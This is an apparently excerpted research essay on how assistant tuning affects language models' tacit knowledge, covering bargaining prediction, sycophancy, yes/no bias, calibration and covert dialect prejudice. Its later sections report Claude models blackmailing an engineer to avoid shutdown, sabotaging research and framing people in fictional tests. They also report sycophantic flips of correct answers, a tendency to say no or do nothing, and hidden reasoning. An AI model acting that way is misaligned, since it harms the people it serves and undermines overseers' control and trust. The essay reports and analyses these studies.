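An *alignment tax* is a loss of ability that comes with tuning a model to be a better assistant. In 2022 Anthropic reported hardly any in its larger models, whose scores improved on almost all evaluations after they were trained to be helpful and harmless. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a clear tax in a much smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B. They instruction-tuned the model, then preference-tuned it on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, testing it throughout the preference tuning. As its reward rose, the model got steadily worse at answering questions about a passage and at translating French into English. On a group of tests labelled common sense, it first got better and then worse.

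The common-sense group mixes different kinds of tests, including PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks and is close to what cooks and drivers know, and ARC, which consists of school science questions. The rise and fall suggests that a little preference tuning may help with such questions but a lot may hurt. However, Lin and colleagues measured the change from the instruction-tuned model, so their result leaves out whatever the model gained or lost during instruction tuning. They also found that averaging the model's weights from before and after preference tuning gave nearly the best compromise between keeping its old abilities and earning reward.

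Newer results are also mixed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Munjal and colleagues in which base models did better than tuned ones on reasoning benchmarks. But in tests by Karouzos and colleagues, tuning made Olmo far more accurate at school mathematics on a first attempt. Benchmarks like these mostly test explicit knowledge, so even consistent results would be weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Comparing models with what people actually do comes closer to testing it.

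### How people read

People slow down when they come to a word they didn't expect, though hardly anyone could say by how much. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of 10. If a language model's predictions resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisals should help predict how long people spend on each word.

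Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested this in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, using two collections of reading times, one from eye-tracking and one in which people moved through the text at their own pace. They scored each model by how much its surprisal improved predictions of reading times beyond simpler predictors such as word length and frequency. A higher score means a better fit to human readers.

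| Model | Eye-tracking, base | Eye-tracking, tuned | Self-paced, base | Self-paced, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |

The tuned version did better in eight of these ten comparisons, although Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that tuned models are often worse than base models at simulating human reading. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3. They also used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is before it sees the next word, and by that measure tuning made LLaMA-2 worse in ten of twelve comparisons.

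The other argument depends on a trend among base models. The better a base model predicts text, the worse its surprisals fit human reading times, apparently because it has become better than people at guessing the next word. Tuning made LLaMA-2 and Falcon worse at predicting ordinary text, so if they had followed the trend, their surprisals would have fit reading times better than they did. Of 34 results for tuned models, 32 showed a worse fit than the trend predicted.

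The trend does not depend on assistant training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's fit to human reading times gets worse once it has trained on more than about two billion words, long before any chat tuning. Later training can also improve the fit. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes extra training on sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Afterwards, GPT-2 small accounted for 73% to 83% of the extra time people spend on such sentences and better fitted their reading of ordinary stories. But it had become worse at predicting text, so some of the gain may reflect the same trend.

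Reading times are therefore roughly neutral evidence on whether tuning deepens the weakness. Models depart from human expectations mostly during base training, and the further effect of tuning depends on the model and the measure.

### How people bargain

The results for choices are much clearer. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their tuned versions at predicting about 10,000 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer, 20 times in a row, whether a product is good, and the buyer has to work out how far to trust the seller.

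At each decision, the researchers gave the model the game so far and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with what the people had done and noted which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out pairs if neither model predicted people well or if either gave too little probability to the permitted answers. They ran the same comparison on single-round games and on choices between lotteries.

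| Task | Pairs where the base model predicted better | Pairs where the tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the longer games and lost most of the others. Prompt format explains only part of this gap. In the main test, where each model got its usual format, the base models won almost ten times as often as the tuned models. The ratio was 5 to 1 when both got plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both got the tuned model's chat format.

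Tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models did in one-round games, which suggests that tuning had not simply damaged them. Shapira and colleagues think that tuning moves a model's predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. Game theorists call a set of strategies a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the one-round games, tuned models' predictions followed the equilibrium more closely than base models' did (average correlation 0.41 against 0.28). People's choices followed it more closely still (0.62), so moving towards the equilibrium improved the predictions. In long games people bluff, take revenge and reward kindness, and raters are unlikely to prefer an assistant that does the same.

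This comparison fits the claim about tacit knowledge better than any of the others. The one-round games come straight from textbooks, while people mostly learn from experience how a partner responds to a third insulting offer. Even in the long games, tuned models won more often in the first round, before the players had any history. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in round one but lost 82 to 4 from round two on. Changing the instructions didn't restore the ability. Base models still led by 105 to 3 when models were asked to predict what a human would do, and by 100 to 6 when they were asked to play a selfish person.

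But the base models may have an advantage simply because they are good at continuing patterns. A player who has rejected four offers will often reject a fifth. Tuning could weaken the tendency to continue a pattern without affecting anything the model has learned about people. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from understanding the opponent, from using the history or from the novelty of the situations.

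The wins are also less independent than their number suggests, because 97 of the 235 comparisons involve Qwen models. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families. Larger models show the effect too. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. If the same holds for the much larger commercial models, whose base versions are not public, Anthropic's encouraging results for large models may not extend to predicting people.

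### Following a stray hint

Someone who knows a subject well shouldn't change a right answer because a stranger has guessed another one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading cues make language models do this. It used multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, logic, common misconceptions and everyday scenes. The cues included a remark that the user has come to believe the answer is C, a distracting fact, and a wrong answer that the model had supposedly given earlier. A *flip* occurs when the model answers correctly without the cue but gives the suggested wrong answer with it.

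The researchers gave the base and chat versions exactly the same prompts and required a single letter as the answer, with no reasoning.

| Model family | Flips, base | Flips, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, almost all of the weakness appeared with tuning. As the claim predicts, these chat models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly when left alone.

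The contrast is probably less extreme than the table's raw counts of flips suggest. A base model that ignores the prompt and writes "A" every time would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never flip, so it would look independent without having considered the question. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by examining the models' internal states. They took prompts on which the chat model had flipped or held firm, and tested how well a probe could use the base model's states to tell the two groups apart. The cue improved the probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families. In the chat models, the equivalent probes scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, though the two ranges use different baselines.

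Qwen is an exception, since its chat version flipped less often than its base version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter the base model's training text and to write some of it. The base model may have learned to flip from that material, but the comparison can't test this. If it did, the comparison understates the effect of assistant training, as it may for other recent base models trained on chatbots' text.

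Other studies disagree about where such biases come from. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found little or no cognitive bias in base models and much more in most of their tuned versions, in pairs such as Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tuned two base models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, then scored the resulting models on 32 biases. The patterns of bias depended mainly on the base model and less on the instruction data.

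That counts against the idea that tuning puts biases into a model that had none. The two findings are compatible, though, because every model in the exchange went through some form of instruction tuning. Tuning in general could strengthen biases while the base model determines which ones appear. Many of these biases are also human ones, so a tuned model with more of them may resemble people more closely in that respect.

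### Yes and no

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A chat model may answer "no" both when asked if you should leave the call and when asked if you should stay on it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports this pattern in four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. With everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers changed by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the question asked about the opposite action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models' answers changed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

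The models also preferred doing nothing. In questions about helping others, people chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting and over 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

To find out where these biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only the chat model showed strong biases towards "no" and towards inaction. The base model's result alone would be weak evidence that chat tuning caused them, because a model that answered at random would also show no bias. Centaur's result strengthens the evidence because Centaur presumably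 does follow the questions. It had also been trained further, so further training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

Raters could miss this because they usually see one phrasing of one question, and "no, don't leave the call" is a sensible answer to it. The contradiction appears only when someone also asks the opposite question. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, concludes that ratings of single answers aren't enough to detect such biases.

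But a bias towards "no" may have little to do with moral judgement. A model could prefer rejecting things, or it could prefer the word "no", or the option printed last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten recent chat models. The study asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, and printed the options in both orders. If *d* is the apparent bias when "yes" comes first and *d*′ the bias when "no" comes first, then

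effect of the word = (*d* + *d*′) ÷ 2

effect of the position = (*d* − *d*′) ÷ 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *d* was −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"). The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and balanced their order, the model showed almost no preference for rejecting (+0.04). Its apparent moral caution was therefore mostly a preference for the word "no" and the position it appeared in.

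GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. Its apparent bias was only −0.08, but the test with neutral labels showed a strong preference for approving (+0.42). Current chat models therefore don't all share a bias towards "no", and the pattern in Llama 3.1 may come from how Meta tuned that model. Huang tested no base models, so these results don't show what tuning changed.

Tuning can also make a model more likely to agree with statements. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) put four small models through instruction tuning and then preference tuning on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and tested them at each stage. Agreement with stereotypes about groups of people rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during instruction tuning. The models also got better at recognising immoral acts, missing about 39% of them after tuning compared with 56.8% before.

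Li and colleagues count the first change as a loss and the second as a gain, but a greater readiness to say "yes" could explain both. They asked the models whether they agreed with each stereotype, where "yes" was always the bad answer, and whether each act was against human morality, where "yes" was always the good answer because all of the acts were wrong. To check this explanation, they would have needed matched cases in which the right answer was "no", as with the car wash question. They do suggest that tuning made the models more inclined to agree with users.

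The other results are harder to explain that way. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, where models choose among four or five options, fell by about a quarter, again mostly because of instruction tuning. Leaks of private information that the user had asked the model to protect rose by 12%, and toxic language hardly changed. The drop in truthfulness supports the claim, though these are old models with at most seven billion parameters. The instruction tuning also used the answers that workers had preferred, and Chehbouni and colleagues say many of these were poor. Better data might have had a different effect.

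### How sure a model should be

Experienced people usually have a sense of how far to trust their own judgement. In a model, the nearest equivalent is *calibration*: among the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives a 70% probability, about 70% are right. Base models are often well calibrated, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it. Suppose that the right answer to a certain kind of question is A with probability *q* and otherwise B, and that the model gives A the probability *p*. Training to predict text minimises the average of

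−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best strategy for the model is to match the true odds.

Now suppose that developers give the model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability *p*, its average reward is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.7, a model that answers A 70% of the time averages 0.58 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.70. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in the more likely answer, although the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. Preference tuning can have the same effect if raters like definite answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that benchmarks often add to the problem because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is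 always worth making.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports results that fit this reasoning. It measures a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, even some with under a billion parameters. The paper also compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the version with only instruction tuning, which also learns by predicting text, were better calibrated than the version that then went through preference tuning, which was significantly miscalibrated. Each version was trained from the one before it, so the comparison shows more clearly than most which stage harmed calibration.

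This gives the claim limited support. Tuning can make a model overconfident without changing which answer it prefers, so accuracy stays the same or even improves while the model's confidence becomes a less useful signal. That signal may still be recoverable. Squaring the probabilities, as typicality bias did in the jar example, would turn a well-calibrated 70% into about 84%, and reversing that step would restore the 70%, though real tuning is harder to reverse.

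The same sharpening would affect choices that have no right answer. Suppose a base model, prompted to pick a number from 1 to 10, output 7 a fifth of the time, with the rest split evenly among the other nine numbers. If these probabilities were squared and rescaled to sum to 1, it would output 7 about 36% of the time.

Tuning may also make models more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 paraphrases of the same questions. Wording accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's, and the base model was already well calibrated on single phrasings. Someone who understands a question should give much the same answer however it is worded, so this result also favours the claim, though Llama 2 dates from 2023.

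The chat format could cause some of this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in that format, so they couldn't show whether a model was badly calibrated in general or only when speaking as the assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This suggests that the assistant character may account for part of the overconfidence, and that changing the format might remove that part without further training.

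### Prejudice that models do not state

Tuning can change what a model says about a subject without changing the associations behind its judgements. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this for race in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They measured overt stereotypes by asking models about African Americans directly. To measure covert stereotypes without mentioning race, they gave the models pairs of texts, such as "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the African American English version, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as descriptions of the writer.

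In the models tested, dialect affected decisions about speakers as well as the adjectives used to describe them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what effect human feedback had. For each model, they took the five adjectives it associated most strongly with the group and rated them from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

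| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging from dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The stated opinions became much more favourable, while the unstated ones changed only slightly, well within the range of chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and raters know about open racism and train against it, but that the usual feedback data contains nothing to teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

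This prejudice, though not knowledge, resembles tacit knowledge in that it shows in the model's judgements but not in its explicit statements. The result fits the idea that tuning mostly changes expression and leaves what the model learned from text in place. The judgements stayed about the same after tuning while the gap between them and the model's stated views grew, so the result doesn't show that tuning makes judgement worse.

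GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them isolates the effect of tuning less well than comparing the three versions of Mistral. The covert test relies on the probabilities of sentences that a chat model would rarely write, and Pasternak's results suggest that these can be a poor guide to what a tuned model has learned.

### Answers without reasoning

Several of the clearest losses come from tests that gave the model no chance to reason before answering. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities of the next word, and Gupta and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter. This makes the comparison with base models fairer, since base models haven't learned to reason at length before answering. But many current chat models reason first, and that reasoning may reveal that the user's hint is wrong or that the other player has been lying for ten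 rounds.

Reasoning doesn't reliably fix these problems, though. In Huang's tests, every bias was small when Claude Opus 5 reasoned at maximum effort, but across the ten models, reasoning changed the biases more often than it removed them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also found that step-by-step reasoning spoiled the calibration of base models by making them underconfident.

Most leading developers now train their chat models both to reason and to please raters, which makes the newest models the hardest to compare with their base versions. If one of them predicted people's bargaining better than its base version, preference tuning could still have made its predictions worse, with reasoning more than making up for the loss. Testing the chat model with and without reasoning would help separate the two effects, but a model that has learned to rely on reasoning may do unusually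 badly when it has to answer at once.

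## Ways to recover tacit knowledge

The remedy depends on why the knowledge is missing from the model's answers. If the model never learned it because nobody wrote it down, developers have to supply it, perhaps from records of what skilled people do. If the model learned it but leaves it out, developers can change the tuning or have the model reason before it answers. Users can sometimes draw the knowledge out themselves, but only if they suspect that something is missing. They can ask for several answers, have the model describe the situation first, or give it another character to play.

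### Rules from experts' behaviour

Experts often can't explain how they decide, but other people can record what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat model could explain experts' decisions from such records. The records came from mathematics tutoring conversations with children in grades one to five. Each contained a conversation up to a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given instead. In one, a child said that Mike had 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

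The researchers put 320 of these records into GPT-4o's prompt and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. In a typical run it produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers compared these steps with a framework that an earlier team had built by interviewing four expert tutors. Its three steps, each with a list of options, are to infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind the strategy.

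Novices with no experience tutoring mathematics then replied to five mistakes each. They were in five groups of about 90, four with guidance to follow and one without. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts'.

| Guidance the novices received | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
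| GPT-4o's steps, written without the records | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the records, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the records, any number | −0.09 |

Novices who followed the unrestricted steps scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices who followed the experts' framework. Nearly all of their advantage over the framework group was in caring (0.82 points). The difference in usefulness was about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The eight unrestricted steps begin with acknowledging the child's effort, and around 60% of replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework includes encouragement as only one of many options.

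The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about what experts can put into words than the paper's title suggests. The framework reads like a scheme for classifying a tutor's decisions, and may be hard for a novice to follow as instructions. The novices also saw only one version of each set of steps, so a single well-placed sentence about praise could account for much of the result.

The scoring is another weak point. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (correlation 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Replies that GPT-4o wrote using the eight steps scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies, on a scale that also counted how human the replies sounded. Nobody measured whether any child learned more, and GPT-4o may have outscored the expert teachers partly because the scale favors the way chat models write.

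Besides praise, GPT-4o seems to have learned something from the records about correcting mistakes in mathematics that general advice leaves out. Cho and colleagues also had it write replies using general tutoring tips from two college websites. The tips worked about as well overall as the eight steps and made the replies at least as caring, but the eight steps made the replies more useful by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

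GPT-4o, a tuned model, could put part of a practice into words once it had examples of the practice, which counts against saying that chat models are simply weak at tacit knowledge. Newer Claude models could do the same, though the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku could not. The result still fits the idea that text leaves out practical knowledge, because the steps GPT-4o wrote without the examples helped novices no more than the experts' framework did.

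The method takes few resources to run, but it needs records of expert behaviour, and here experts had to write replies to hundreds of mistakes. With only one to three records, the quality of GPT-4o's replies was unstable and no better than that of the experts' replies, and it levelled off only with many more. Tutoring by text also leaves an unusually complete record of the work, whereas a log of what a baker types would contain very little of what the baker does. The researchers leave to future studies the question of whether their results extend to work that is harder to observe. They tested only mathematics tutoring and only immediately after the training.

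### Ten million choices

Developers can also skip the rules and train a model directly on what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* with Centaur, the model that showed no strong bias towards "no" in the moral dilemmas. They described 160 psychology experiments in words and added more than ten million choices by some 60,000 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far in the experiment.

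Many of these experiments resemble a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The player must decide when to stay with the machine that has paid best and when to try the other to learn more about it. People do this without being able to say how they weigh the two, so their choices contain knowledge that their explanations would leave out. Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did, which many language models fail to do.

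The researchers scored each model by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Centaur's score for new participants was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way. The last column covers models that psychologists designed for the particular kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
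|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, when training had two or more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted people better than Llama even on tasks unlike those in its training, though its predictions on logical reasoning were still poor. It also kept its scores on standard tests of ability. So further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. Chat tuning did so in the long bargaining games that Shapira and colleagues studied, but the effect depends on what the training rewards.

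Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and critics have mostly attacked that claim. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Pirolli adds that an early version of the Centaur paper called it the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version is more cautious. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises doubts about whether matching choices show that a model's mechanisms match a person's. One possible reply is that Centaur's internal states predicted people's brain activity better after the training, even though the training used no brain data.

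The critics' point about whether Centaur thinks like a person matters for questions unlike the experiments, even if the user only cares about getting good advice. Methods that give the same answer on one problem can give different answers on a new one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add the way a schoolchild does, even when both get the right sum.

A more basic difficulty with using human choices to improve an assistant is that they include human mistakes. In the poll about the car wash, 28.5% of people chose walking, so a model that predicted people perfectly would give "walk" a probability of 28.5%. That prediction would be useful to a psychologist but would be bad advice for a driver. Developers would have to choose whose decisions to learn from, which is easy for chess but harder for everyday life, where there is no record of who makes sensible decisions.

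Training Centaur took about five days on a single high-end chip, since it adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original ones. Collecting ten million choices from scratch would cost far more than the training. Nobody seems to have tested Centaur on questions like the car wash one, or trained a chat model on such choices to see whether it gives better practical advice while remaining a usable assistant.

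### Training on the reasons

If a model already has the knowledge, tuning could teach it to act on it. The best evidence for this comes from ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct older Claude models that misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model running a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

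The model already had the relevant knowledge. In one example, it wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but then argued that its goal came first. A model fails in much the same way when it notes that sand will run out of a funnel and then calculates the number of trips anyway.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example answers and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

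| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the model resisting temptations much like those in the test, but they had little effect. Examples that also gave the reasons for resisting worked much better. The advice in the last row worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though it dealt with dilemmas that a person faced and the model had nothing to gain.

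The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. Anthropic had trained two public models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

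This is evidence against Broersen's view that what a chatbot states never guides what it does, since learning to explain a principle to others changed the model's own behavior. It also suggests that if developers tried to improve a model's practical sense by training it on thousands of questions about car washes, the model might learn only to answer questions about car washes.

A closer equivalent would be to train a model on answers that explain why the car has to come along, or why a lamp doesn't need a van, and then test it on other kinds of conditions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It would probably take more work than you would expect from the three million tokens, because the quality of the advice depended on careful rewriting. Claude revised each answer against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and when the researchers left this step out, misbehaviour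 rose to 19%. No such document exists for what cooks and drivers know, and the people who wrote one would omit much of the knowledge they always leave unstated.

Ratings alone would not have been enough either. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to select the training answers, the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think the reward model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor sense of how to behave in these situations.

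### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories narrated the characters' thinking, so they could show the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

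Documents taught the model facts about its intended character better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns to absorb facts from documents during its original training, whereas chat examples mostly teach it how to use them. If that holds for other subjects, a developer who wanted to add practical knowledge should put it in the kind of text experienced people write, such as a plumber's account of a bad day, and use tuning to teach the model when to bring it up. But this is a guess based on experiments on values, and the plumber's account would also have to include the details that plumbers usually omit.

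Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can change what a model learns from later tuning. They first trained models on texts discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Models trained on texts about different specifications could then learn different values from identical tuning. Tuning for helpfulness might likewise teach a model to please the user or to solve the user's problem, depending partly on what the model learned beforehand about its purpose.

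### How well the training carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems made it behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. The effect didn't carry over to more realistic tests of the model as a chat assistant or an agent, and training on documents about well-behaved systems made little difference in those tests either. OpenAI calls these results early and remains interested in other versions of the method.

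Researchers at Anthropic have also become more cautious. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which some training carried over and other training on nearly the same dilemmas didn't, but it suggests that the success with advice is not typical. A developer who tried the same approach on practical knowledge should expect it to fail by default, and would need a separate test to find out whether it had worked.

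The choice of test is becoming more important as corrections become easier to make. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. But Kutasov and colleagues also improved a target benchmark score by training on cases like their test, and they could infer little from that score about how the model behaved elsewhere.

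An automated researcher could presumably raise scores on SaliTrap in the same way, by teaching the model to reject more plans, including good ones. The matched pairs in *The Model Says Walk* would be a safer target because they also penalise unnecessary caution. Even then, a developer would have to leave some kinds of condition out of training entirely and test the model on them, for example by checking that a model trained on closed shops and flat tyres also recognises when a plan requires taking the car.

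### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering requires no new knowledge, and most leading models can already do it. Calderon and colleagues found that it clearly helps models recall facts. It can also help with unstated conditions, since Grok 4.1 usually chose driving with reasoning but never without it.

Yet GPT-5.4, running with its normal reasoning settings, still missed more than half of the conditions about absent objects, and telling models to think step by step did not reliably make them more selective. Reasoning may help more when the question contains a clue to the missing knowledge. A question about where Oasis first played names the band and asks for a place, so the model can write down related facts until one leads to the answer. The car wash question mentions only a distance and two ways to travel, so a model can reason at length about exercise, fuel and parking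 without mentioning where the car is.

The tutoring study hints that what a model writes first affects how well it answers. GPT-4o wrote a list of steps for responding to mistakes without seeing any expert's replies, and the researchers then gave it these steps while it answered pupils. Its score rose by 0.43 points over its unaided score, about as much as with the experts' framework. Without guidance, it tended to give explanations such as 6 times 9 plus 2 makes 56, which leaves the child nothing to work out. GPT-4o evidently knew that a good tutor asks guiding questions, because it could write the rule, but it had to be given the rule to apply it. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the unaided model had no way of knowing that it would be penalised for giving the answer away.

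Writing out general principles before a particular answer could therefore be more effective than reasoning for longer. Jo's prompt did something similar, and this approach carries the same risk of working for only one model and one kind of question. Kutasov and colleagues can't show whether it is more effective, because their training examples had extended reasoning switched off and the reasons they taught Claude to give were part of the answer the user reads.

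Reasoning takes extra time and computation for every answer, including the many that were right anyway, whereas a change to the tuning only has to be made once. It may also become harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it considered a condition. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the car could affect its answer even if the written reasoning never mentioned it.

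Nobody seems to have published results for the same model on the matched pairs with reasoning on and off. If reasoning helps the model use unstated conditions, it should recommend driving more often when the car needs washing, but still recommend walking to buy the gift card. If reasoning only makes the model more careful, it will recommend driving in both cases.
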